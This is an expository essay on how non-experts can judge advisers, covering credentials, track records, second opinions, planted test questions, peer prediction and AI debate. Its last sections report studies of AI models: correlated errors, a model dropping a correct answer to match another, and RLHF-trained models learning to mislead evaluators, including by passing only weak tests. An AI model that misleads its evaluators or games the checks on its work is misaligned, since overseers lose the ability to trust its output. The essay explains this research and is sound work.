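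Credentials are indirect evidence that other experts agree with an adviser on the fundamentals. Goldman assumes that examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. Much of a certificate's appeal is that it is easy to look up, but it is only as reliable as the examiners. Guerrero describes institutions that exist to make people look qualified, and rankings that rate everyone who pays as excellent. A genuine credential can also mislead if its holder uses it to suggest expertise in a related subject that outsiders cannot distinguish from his own. The owner might mistake the technician's certificate in installing networks for one in securing them.

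A profession can have strict examinations even when its members have little real skill to test. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that this was true of much of the mental health profession. Clinical psychologists also did badly in Shanteau's review.

### Interests and biases

If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, it is common sense to trust the other more. Goldman agrees, and adds that interests can also distort an honest expert's opinion. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by pharmaceutical companies.

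This does not show how much of the gap was bias, because companies may prefer to pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. Either way, when 95 per cent of company-funded reports avoid an unfavourable conclusion, one more such report gives a reader little reason to favour the drug.

Information about advisers' interests is relatively easy to get, but often every adviser has an interest. The technician chose the software and would look careless if the records were exposed, while the consultant earns money by fixing exposed records. Guerrero notes that telling a customer that a seller wants to sell is little help, because she already knows it. In public disputes, each side accuses the other of being motivated by money. Levy thinks that climate scientists are under much less financial pressure than the industry's advocates, but they do depend on grants, and a layperson who is unsure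 whom to trust may find it hard to weigh these pressures against each other.

Money can also corrupt without anyone saying anything false. According to Levy, tobacco companies paid for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking. A reader who checked those findings would have found them sound, but could still have come away with the wrong idea of what causes most lung cancer. Goldman is more worried about a bias that an entire field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to attract funding, because the other experts a layperson might consult have it too.

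Sometimes an expert's interests make him more believable. Guerrero retells the story of the Chinese airline officials who had to make sure their computers would survive the change of date to 2000, and who were flying on one of the airline's planes when it happened. The owner could ask whether the technician keeps his own customers' records in the software he recommends. If he does, he probably believes it is safe, although he may be wrong.

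### Waiting for the eclipse

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence for judging an expert. But to know how often an expert has been right, a layperson would have to know the right answers, which she seems to lack.

His solution is that a claim is esoteric only at a certain time or from a certain position. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she has some way of knowing that they lack. Similarly, a driver can see whether a car runs after it has been repaired.

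Many of these questions have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely. Someone who knows only the year of an eclipse will guess the day correctly about once in 365 tries, and will guess two eclipses in a row about once in 133,000. If a real astronomer is always right, a single correct prediction multiplies the odds that the forecaster is an astronomer by 365, whereas a repaired router multiplied the odds that the technician was competent by only 1.5. The forecaster may have copied the dates from an astronomer's table, in which case the prediction is still reliable but the astronomer deserves the credit.

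Goldman then extends the method to experts whose results nobody can see. If some people have proved their expertise through visible results, such as a correctly predicted eclipse or a repaired car, the people they train or recommend are probably competent too.

A layperson will often lack access to experts' track records. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research the expert witnesses. In some disputes, even specialists disagree about what counts as a success. Levy's example is the recession that began in 2008. One study linked it to more than 250,000 additional cancer deaths in developed countries, while other research finds that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. If researchers can't settle how many people died, a layperson can hardly judge how well economists and epidemiologists predicted the death toll.

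### What anyone can look up

This problem particularly interests political philosophers because voters have to judge policies that rest on research they cannot assess. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) argues that voters need only judge which experts are trustworthy and what those experts agree on. She tests her criteria on global warming and concludes that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply them.

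One of them is a ladder of expertise, which Levy describes. A person with a doctorate outranks one with a master's degree, who outranks one with a first degree. Active researchers stand higher still, and the winners of major grants and awards higher than other researchers. Anderson also has criteria for honesty and for what she calls epistemic responsibility, which roughly means taking proper care over one's claims. Guerrero, drawing partly on these, lists things that should count against an expert:

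- faking data, plagiarising, or quoting selectively
- hiding data and methods, or avoiding review by other experts
- repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without answering them
- claiming expertise outside one's own field
- selling opinions, especially ones that contradict what the expert has said elsewhere.

Many of these signs are visible to someone who cannot judge the expert's conclusions. The owner doesn't need to understand encryption to notice that the technician has ignored the question about backups three times. Such signs would be useful when she cannot see her advisers' results. Guerrero cautions that nobody has compiled this kind of record for most experts, and that the information available online is patchy and often comes from the experts themselves.

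The ladder can also mislead, because some people near the top take the wrong side. Levy names Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, as an ally of the "merchants of doubt", the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's term for people who promoted false scientific controversies.

When an adviser has no track record, the user can judge him with a "clear box" model, which looks at what goes into his answers. Counting his successes would treat him as a black box, since it ignores how he reaches those answers. One rough version of the clear box model multiplies five things: how much relevant data the adviser has seen, his motivation to get the answer right, his raw ability, the quality of his methods, and the time he has spent. Nobody has measured how much each one matters, so the result is not a real score. Multiplying them is still sensible because a large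 amount of one can't make up for the absence of another. The technician, who rarely hears about the openings he leaves, has spent plenty of time on the work but has almost no data. The owner could discover this by asking him how he finds out about his mistakes, though she would have much more trouble judging his methods.

### Does it take an expert to use these signs?

That last difficulty may affect every sign on the list. Levy's objection is that a layperson would already need expertise to use them well, so they can't replace it. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

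1. The layperson can't judge the disputed question herself, so she looks for signs of which expert is reliable.
2. Each sign works only under some condition. The unanswered objection must be a good one, the experts who agree must be independent enough, the examiners must be competent, the payment must be of a kind that distorts judgement, and the past successes must be relevant to the new question.
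3. In a dispute that has gone on for some time, the experts disagree about these conditions too.
4. To settle whether a condition holds, she would need to know the field, or how it relates to neighbouring fields.
5. She doesn't, and therefore the signs can't show her whom to trust unless she already trusts the right people.

Levy supports the fourth step by comparing laypeople with experts who judge questions outside their own field, which philosophers call *epistemic trespassing*. Such experts are usually unreliable despite their training, and he sees no reason why a layperson would do better. She may not even be able to tell who is trespassing. One philosopher classed the physicist William Happer as a trespasser for denying that human activity is changing the climate. But climate science draws heavily on physics, so being a physicist does not settle whether he is trespassing.

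Levy thinks that people use these signs to extend trust they already have, and he does not deny that they are often right to use them. Someone who trusts a university will trust its graduates, and someone who trusts a television channel will believe a caption describing a guest as an expert. People who end up with false beliefs about the climate do the same, but they start from worse sources. Telling them to check credentials more carefully won't help, because they will check them with the people they trust.

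Levy would therefore give up on the novice/expert problem and try to improve the environment in which people place their trust. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew sellers personally, governments and trade associations developed other ways to guarantee quality. Levy wants something similar for information, so that reliable sources reach more people than unreliable ones and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He admits this is hard to do without giving governments or companies a power they would be tempted to abuse.

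### Where trust can start

The best reply to Levy is already in Goldman's eclipse.

Anyone can see an adviser's track record, whatever university or television channel they trust, so at least some trust doesn't rest on earlier trust. Levy accepts that track records help people choose between mechanics. But he argues that if a visible record could settle public controversies, people would already have used it to end them.

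That is plausible for climate change, but nobody has yet run the obvious checks on the shop owner's two advisers. She might find within an hour that the consultant has a history of inventing faults, or that the technician has never worked on security.

Levy also grants in a footnote that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because the layperson can build on whatever the experts agree about. If both advisers agree that there is a backup folder and disagree only about whether outsiders can open it, their esoteric dispute becomes an exoteric one. The owner can test it by trying the folder's address on a phone that isn't logged in.

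Where no such test exists, she has to start from results she can see, as Goldman proposes, and work outward through a chain of recommendations that becomes less reliable as it gets longer. Her technician has proved himself on routers, but if he recommends a security specialist, he may be judging outside his expertise. Suppose he chooses the right specialist nine times in ten, and that the specialist is right about which inspector to hire, and the inspector about the records, equally often. If a mistake at any step spoils the result, the whole chain will be right only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

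### Status and accuracy

In 2011, the ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues published a test of whether professional standing predicts accuracy. They asked groups of experts to predict how well they themselves and their peers would answer questions in their field, then gave them the questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings were a poor guide to who gave accurate answers.

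The study suggests that an owner gains little by choosing the more eminent of two qualified advisers. It doesn't show that qualifications are useless for telling a specialist from an amateur, because everyone in these groups was already an expert.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a much longer test, described in his 2005 book. Over about two decades, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Simple statistical rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than the experts. A doctorate or long experience made almost no difference to accuracy, and the experts the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Kahneman and Klein would not expect much skill in long-range political forecasting, so status may be a better guide in fields such as astronomy, where experts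 can learn from their mistakes.

### Confidence before and after a mistake

People tend to believe confident advisers, which is reasonable if advisers are confident mainly when they are right. In two experiments published in 2007, the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and her colleagues asked people to judge the credibility of witnesses, some of whom had made an error. An error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail than if they had expressed doubt about it. After an error, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a more confident one. People were apparently judging the witnesses' calibration, or how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and not just their confidence.

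In later experiments, published in 2019, Tenney and her colleagues found that this correction depended on how the adviser had shown confidence. Overconfident advisers made a better first impression than cautious ones. Once people learned how the advisers had performed, they thought worse of those who had put their overconfidence into words. Those who had shown it only through their manner kept their advantage, perhaps because a firm voice, unlike a statement, cannot be proved false. The owner would do well to ask for a probability, which she can later use to judge the adviser.

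A user can judge an adviser by his record only if she learns how his advice turned out. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun reported in 2013 that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people could see how accurate they had been. When that information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether they were right or not. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in paying to see his past results.

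## Second opinions and questions with known answers

A user who cannot look up an adviser's past results can still gather new evidence. The shop owner could ask a second adviser about her records and see whether the two agree, or she could include a question whose answer somebody already knows. Comparing two answers takes no expertise, but it is hard to make sure that the advisers have not copied each other and cannot tell which question is the test.

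### What agreement is worth

Suppose two advisers each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. When they agree, they are therefore right 64 / 68 = 94 per cent of the time.

If the second adviser always copies the first, as a follower of Goldman's guru does, his answer adds no information. If each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time on his own, and the second copies the first on a random half of the questions and answers the rest independently, both are right on 72 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 12 per cent.

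| How often the second adviser copies | They agree | They are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 68% | 94% |
| Half the time | 84% | 86% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

Advisers who have had no contact can still make the same mistakes, for instance because they learned from the same faulty manual. This also makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

The 94 per cent is an average over both answers, and an unexpected answer deserves less trust. Suppose only one shop in ten has exposed records. Two independent advisers who both say "safe" are right more than 99 per cent of the time, but if both say "exposed", they are right only 64 per cent of the time. Two warnings are a good reason to pay for an inspection, but they don't prove that the records are exposed.

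### AI models that make the same mistakes

The owner could ask three AI systems from three companies her question within a few minutes. Whether their answers count as three separate opinions depends on how often the systems get the same questions wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means the models always fail together. For two equally accurate advisers answering yes-or-no questions, a correlation of 0.56 has the same effect as one copying the other 56 per cent of the time. If each is right 92 per cent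 of the time, then when they agree, they are right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with over 99 per cent if their errors were independent.

Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small ones that anyone can download, but the small models were right just 66 per cent of the time. On these figures, when a leading model and a small one agree, they are right about 94 per cent of the time, which is about the same as when two leading models agree. They would also disagree on about a third of questions, and the leading model would usually be the one to believe.

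*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model, which come from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. This contradicted the paper's expectation that an auditing model from another family would share fewer errors with the model it checked.

Agreement should be more convincing when there are several wrong answers to choose from, because independent mistakes would scatter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 models, found that models' mistakes scatter much less than independent ones would. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know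 Colombian Law?* (2026) found that two wrong models gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on its legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of those questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right 98.4 per cent of the time, but a user who doesn't know the law can't tell which one.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of the models failed on the same 17 problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those.

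In one study, five AI models shared errors that probably came from the uncorrected versions of published texts. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked the models 59 questions, each about an official or scientific text that its publisher had later corrected. On three questions, all five gave the uncorrected version, so a user who compared their answers would have found no disagreement. For example, they all said that a safety test for plastics in contact with food was optional, as the EU had first published, although the corrected regulation makes it mandatory.

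A second opinion from a human may add more than one from another AI model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The paper tested older models, and forecasting differs from technical advice.

Another AI model may be more useful for finding faults in advice than for voting on it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the defects that AI reviewers reported. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52 per cent, and reviews by different models overlapped by 37 to 46 per cent. Some of the extra findings may be false alarms, but the owner can pass each one to her technician, and she can check it herself if it concerns an open folder.

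### When the second opinion also has something to sell

Human experts often sell what they recommend, so a second opinion may discourage them from lying as well as catch their mistakes. Suppose a technician earns 40 euros from an honest repair and 100 from selling a router the customer doesn't need. If a customer who gets an honest second opinion takes her business elsewhere, lying is more profitable than honesty only if fewer than 60 per cent of customers get an honest second opinion.

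If second opinions made all technicians honest, nobody would pay for one, and lying would become profitable again. Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, showed that customers' search for several opinions can also lead experts to specialise in different levels of service. Whether search or reputation keeps experts honest depends on how much it costs to find one and get a diagnosis.

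Competition can also make diagnoses less careful. In *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) studied experts whose diagnoses require effort that customers cannot see. They found a tension between competing on price and diagnosing carefully, so customers who seek several low-priced opinions may get less careful diagnoses.

*Second opinions in markets for expert services* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2016) found that letting customers pay for a second opinion significantly reduced overtreatment in a laboratory market. The working-paper version reports that the savings were larger than the extra search costs. Customers bought more second opinions when the price was lower, but overtreatment did not fall further.

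Whether a second opinion is worth buying depends on how likely the customer thinks it is that the first recommendation was wrong, and on how reliably the second adviser would catch the error. If a quarter of recommended 300-euro routers are unnecessary, an adviser who always spots these saves the owner 75 euros on average, which is more than a 60-euro fee. An adviser who spots only four in five saves her 60 euros on average, so she gains nothing after paying the fee. In a model by Obradovits and Plaickner (2023), total welfare can be highest when search is expensive, because cheap search leads some customers to search wastefully or buy treatments that don't work.

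The effort of finding someone new also gives the first expert an advantage. *Doing Less for More* (Xu, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest expert can exploit this by first selling a cheap repair that he knows is inadequate. When it fails, the customer finds it easier to return to him than to look for someone else, and he sells her the expensive repair as well.

Field evidence is less encouraging than the laboratory results. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) sent undercover customers with a broken computer to 103 repair shops in Germany. Some customers said only that it did not start. Others added that another shop had diagnosed a hardware problem, and some of these also said that the other shop had called it irreparable, which was false. Shops repaired the computer about equally often, 76 per cent of the time without a previous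 opinion and 74 per cent with one. But successful repairs cost an average of 228 euros when customers mentioned a previous opinion, compared with 189 euros when they did not.

Bindra and colleagues suggest that a shop may expect a customer on her second visit to accept whatever it offers, or may take the false diagnosis as a sign that she is inexperienced. Their experiment tested the effect of mentioning a second opinion, and a customer who compares two quotes without saying so might do better. In the study by Gottschalk and colleagues, dentists also hardly reacted when a patient said he had uploaded his X-ray to an online advice service and was waiting for a reply.

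Telling the first adviser that a second opinion is available can make his advice worse. Sah and Loewenstein's *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions* reports four experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew that a second opinion was available. The bias was greater when they knew that the second opinion was of low quality, and smaller when it was good and easy to get.

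Honest advisers can disagree too, and Baumann and Rasch (2023) allow for this in their model in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*. If two honest advisers are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32 per cent of yes-or-no questions.

### Who pays for the diagnosis

Customers can also use one expert's diagnosis to buy from another seller. A technician might spend an hour working out that a customer needs a 40-euro part, and the customer might then order it online for 25 euros. *Experts vs. discounters* examines what happens when many customers do this and nobody can see how much effort went into the diagnosis.

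In the model, an expert can't charge for diagnosis, because she could collect the fee without making one. She also can't earn a markup on the expensive product, or she would recommend it to everyone. All her income has to come from the markup on the cheap product, but customers who learn that they need it are the ones who buy from the discounter instead. If switching is easy, she can't sustain consistently honest diagnosis.

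Under some conditions, experts respond by making their advice less reliable, sometimes recommending the cheap product without doing a diagnosis. A customer who gets that recommendation can't be sure the cheap product will be enough, so he stays with the expert, who will make up for a failure, rather than going to the discounter, who won't. If customers could see and prove the effort that went into the diagnosis, the expert could charge for it and the problem would disappear.

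Another solution is to pay one expert to diagnose and another to treat. In a laboratory test, this arrangement reduced overtreatment but increased undertreatment. Bester and Dahm's *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* shows that the right payments could in theory prevent both, even if only the customer knows whether the treatment worked. If the customer reports that it failed, the diagnostician gets little, which gives him a reason to diagnose carefully. The treating expert then gets more than he otherwise would, so the customer does not save money by falsely reporting a failure.

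This is practical for prescriptions but not for gearbox repairs. It also depends on the customer noticing a failure, so it would not protect the shop's records.

### The greedy doctor

The greedy doctor problem is a thought experiment about advice with no visible results. A rich patient with no medical knowledge wants a doctor to tell him regularly whether he is ill. The doctor cares only about money, so the patient has to find a payment scheme that leads the doctor to give correct diagnoses.

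Simple payment schemes don't reward a doctor for an accurate diagnosis. A doctor who earns a fee for each illness will always find one, and a doctor who is paid for good health will declare every patient healthy. A flat fee gives the doctor no reason to look. If the patient pays for a good reading on some instrument, the doctor will try to improve the reading instead of the patient's health.

The patient could hire two doctors and pay them only when they agree, but then both could say "ill" every time. A cleverer scheme pays the first doctor only if both say "healthy" and the second only if both say "ill". Suppose the patient is equally likely to be healthy or ill at each visit.

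| What the doctors do | Each doctor's chance of earning the fee | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Both report what they find | 50% | 100% |
| Both report the opposite | 50% | 0% |
| Both alternate between "healthy" and "ill" | 50% | 50% |
| Each tosses his own coin | 25% | 50% |
| Each always gives the answer that can earn him money | 0% | 50% |

The doctors are paid for coordinating, and the truth is only one of the things they could coordinate on. Even if they start out honest, they may not stay honest. The first doctor can never earn anything by saying "ill", so he loses nothing by always saying "healthy". For the same reason, the second doctor can always say "ill", and then neither earns a fee. Simulated doctors who learned this game by trial and error ended up doing this.

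A third proposal adds a detective who sees the past diagnoses and tries to predict the next one. The detective earns the fee if the prediction is right, and the doctor earns it otherwise. This stops the doctor from saying "ill" every time or following a simple pattern. But the doctor can toss a coin, which is as unpredictable as an honest report when the patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy at each visit. When illness is rare, an honest doctor earns less than one who tosses a coin. If the patient is healthy at 95 per cent of visits and the detective always predicts "healthy", an honest doctor is paid at only 5 per cent of visits, while one who tosses a coin is paid at half of them.

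None of these schemes includes a case where anyone but the doctors knows the truth. The patient could add one by secretly sending the doctor someone they know is healthy. Suppose one patient in 20 is such a test, and each false diagnosis earns the doctor 200 euros. Lying to a healthy-looking patient then earns 0.95 × 200 = 190 euros on average, so lying is unprofitable if the fine for failing the test is more than 190 / 0.05 = 3,800 euros.

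### Planted questions

Questions with known answers also measure competence, provided that they resemble the real questions and the adviser can't recognise them as tests. An adviser who is wrong 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of answering all ten correctly if given ten such questions. With thirty questions, the chance of answering them all correctly falls to 4 per cent.

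| Adviser's error rate | Passes 10 questions | Passes 30 questions | Passes 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 3% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Thirty questions with known answers will expose most poor advisers, but they can't show that an adviser is nearly perfect. A user would need to ask about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching an adviser who is wrong one time in a hundred.

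Researchers who study fraud already test experts with questions whose answers they know. Bindra and colleagues sent repair shops a computer in perfect condition apart from two memory modules they had destroyed. Their university's technicians thought an expert should find the fault in less than ten minutes, yet about 26 per cent of shops failed to repair the computer. Bindra and colleagues blame a lack of skill, since almost anyone can open a repair shop. Gottschalk and colleagues used the same method when they sent a patient with healthy teeth to dentists.

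A layperson can't write expert questions, but a professional body, an insurer or a consumer organisation like the German automobile club, with its undercover motorists, can write them for many users at once. Official sources provide some of the answers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* took its questions from published corrections. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests AI models on current Australian clinical policy, and the models' wrong answers suggest what to ask. Of the 153 wrong answers that could be classified, 66 per cent gave an Australian rule that was no longer in force, 22 per cent gave another country's rule, and 12 per cent matched no rule. Questions about recently changed rules are therefore especially revealing. The test should also use the same set-up as the real question, because every model in one *AusClinBench* experiment did better when it could search the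 web.

Whoever writes the questions has to keep them secret and replace them regularly. An AI system may have learned the answers to published questions in training, and a technician who suspects a test may take more care than usual. With enough questions, they can also show which advisers tend to get the same ones wrong, a check that Hossain and colleagues recommend.

The shop owner could set up one question with a known answer by herself. She could put invented customer records in an online folder that anyone can open, then ask the technician to find every place where outsiders can see customer records. If he misses the folder, he probably hasn't looked very hard. If he finds it, she learns less, because the folder may be easier to find than the real openings.

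A specialist could plant harder faults and use them to estimate how many real ones remain. Programmers call this error seeding. If the technician finds 8 of 10 planted faults, he seems to find about 80 per cent of the real ones too. If he also reports 12 real faults, there are probably about 15 in total, with three still undiscovered. This estimate is too low if the real faults are harder to find than the planted ones.

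### Scoring answers when nobody knows the truth

Peer prediction is meant to score advisers without known answers, by comparing each adviser's answers with those of the others. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, proposed a version called the Bayesian truth serum. Everyone gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

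Suppose 100 security specialists study a description of the shop's system. Forty say that the records are exposed, though the average prediction was that 25 per cent would. The other 60 say that they are safe, compared with a prediction of 75 per cent. The main part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

- "exposed" scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47
- "safe" scores ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22.

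The specialists also earn points for accurate predictions. They can expect honest answers to score well because people treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes that the records are exposed expects this opinion to be more common than others realise, and so expects it to score well. Prelec proved that when there are many respondents with the same background beliefs, and everyone else is honest, a respondent's best strategy is to answer honestly.

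The method can also help find the right answer. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people reject it. Many Americans wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect others to agree. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also know that many people get it wrong, so Harrisburg gets more votes than people predicted. In the researchers' tests, this rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

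The method fails if nobody has the relevant knowledge. Five AI models that all learned the uncorrected food regulation would sincerely give the same wrong answer and predict that the others would too. The method also can't detect the doctors who always report the opposite of what they find, because swapping every "safe" and "exposed" would leave all the scores unchanged. A shop owner is also unlikely to find a hundred specialists for one question.

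### Debate before a layperson

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a form of debate in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge and the winner is rewarded. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, because a false case must contain a mistake and the opponent can point it out to the judge. If one system says the shop's records are safe, the other can give the owner the address of the open backup folder, so the owner can test it.

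Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits and a program as the judge. The judge saw only six pixels of each picture. It identified 59 per cent of the digits when the pixels were random and 89 per cent when two debaters, one honest and one not, took turns choosing them. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tried debate with human judges, who answered questions about stories they could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help.

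Those judges could rely on the quotations, but a layperson with a technical question often can't. Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, used weaker AI models as judges and found that they were reliably more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The judges also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but on other tasks this comparison gave mixed results.

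A 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues tested a situation closer to everyday advice. People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI systems debate or a single system argue for an assigned side. Debate made their judgements about 10 per cent more accurate overall, but people with sceptical views gained less than those with mainstream ones.

A dishonest debater can also hide a mistake, for example by dividing his case into a hundred plausible steps, one of which is false. An honest opponent who can't find that step can only insist that something is wrong, which is unconvincing. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which one side breaks its claim into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can then win without much more computing power than its opponent.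 The proof does not cover arguments whose conclusion changes when those estimates change slightly, and it is a mathematical result rather than a test on human judges.

The debaters' confidence does not show who is right. In another 2025 study, Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen asked AI debaters how likely they were to win. The average answer rose from 73 per cent at the start to 83 per cent by the final round, although only one side in each debate could win.

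*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports experiments in which objections helped only if they contained something new. The experiments used medical questions to which an AI system had given the same answer all eight times. Telling the system to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers. Giving it documents with evidence for the other side overturned 14 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers and only 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the right ones. But if one unanimous answer in ten is wrong, and the evidence overturns 20 per cent of wrong answers and 4 per cent of right ones, most of the overturned answers will have been right.

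AI models can also switch from a right answer to another model's wrong one. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek V3.2, working alone, correctly answered which of two film directors came from the United States. When it saw another model's wrong answer, it wrote that the choice was odd but adopted it "for consistency". The shop owner should therefore get both advisers' answers separately, and only then show each adviser the other's answer and ask them to find fault with it.

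## What an AI adviser is rewarded for

The greedy doctor wanted money, so his patient could at least work out what would tempt him to lie. An AI system that tells the shop owner her records are secure earns no fee if she believes it and loses no customers if a thief finds the backup folder. Principal-agent theory can still help to explain its answer, because its developers rewarded some kinds of answer and not others during training.

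### A fee paid in advance

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable numbers that determine its answers. During part of its training, developers score its answers and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more common. The scores influence the model's advice much as a fee can influence a human adviser's, even if the model doesn't want anything. Similarly, breeding only the friendliest dogs produces friendlier dogs, even though the dogs aren't trying to be chosen.

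The comparison with a paid agent has limits. A technician who might lose his payment has a reason to look for the backup folder today. The model's rewards came before the owner asked her question, so cancelling her subscription won't make this answer more careful. The developer chooses the rewards, and it has its own interests, such as keeping her as a subscriber and spending less on computing. It might save money by having a smaller model answer her, and she might not notice, so the developer can take a hidden action even if the model can't. A bank or shop that builds a chatbot on the model can also add instructions that serve its own interests.

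Economic theory also usually assumes that an agent does whatever benefits it most in the situation at hand. A trained model may instead keep habits that scored well in training after they stop being useful. Its rewards are therefore a guide to its general tendencies, but they are not enough to predict its advice about one particular shop.

### Payment by a judge who cannot check

A common way to score answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of the model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, because having people rate every answer would cost too much.

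The ratings measure whether an answer looks right to someone with limited time and knowledge. Suppose raters approve 90 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and half of the model's answers are right. Its approval rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65 per cent. If it learns to answer 60 per cent of the questions correctly, approval rises to 70 per cent. Approval also rises to 70 per cent if the model learns nothing about the subject but makes its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve half of them. Because both changes receive the same reward, training does not favour learning more right answers over making wrong ones more convincing.

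Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge answers from two small models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for a question about a passage and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements.

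Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the passages, one based on general ratings of chatbots and the other on ratings of answers to this kind of question.

| | Passages, general ratings | Passages, task-specific ratings | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
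| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | up 18.3 points |

The models barely got better at either task. With the task-specific ratings, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The question-answering model had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model's code had become harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

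The reward for programs came from tests rather than from people. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set, which averaged 34 tests. With training, the model got better at passing the two tests it was rewarded for.

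Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on their own models. The wrong answers became more persuasive without any sign of an intention to deceive, so it is hard to say whether such an adviser is dishonest or incompetent.

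The models were small and the evaluators were short of time, so the figures don't show how often current chatbots mislead people. But the evaluators could have found the right answer by reading the whole passage, whereas the shop owner could study her settings page for a week and still not know whether her records are safe.

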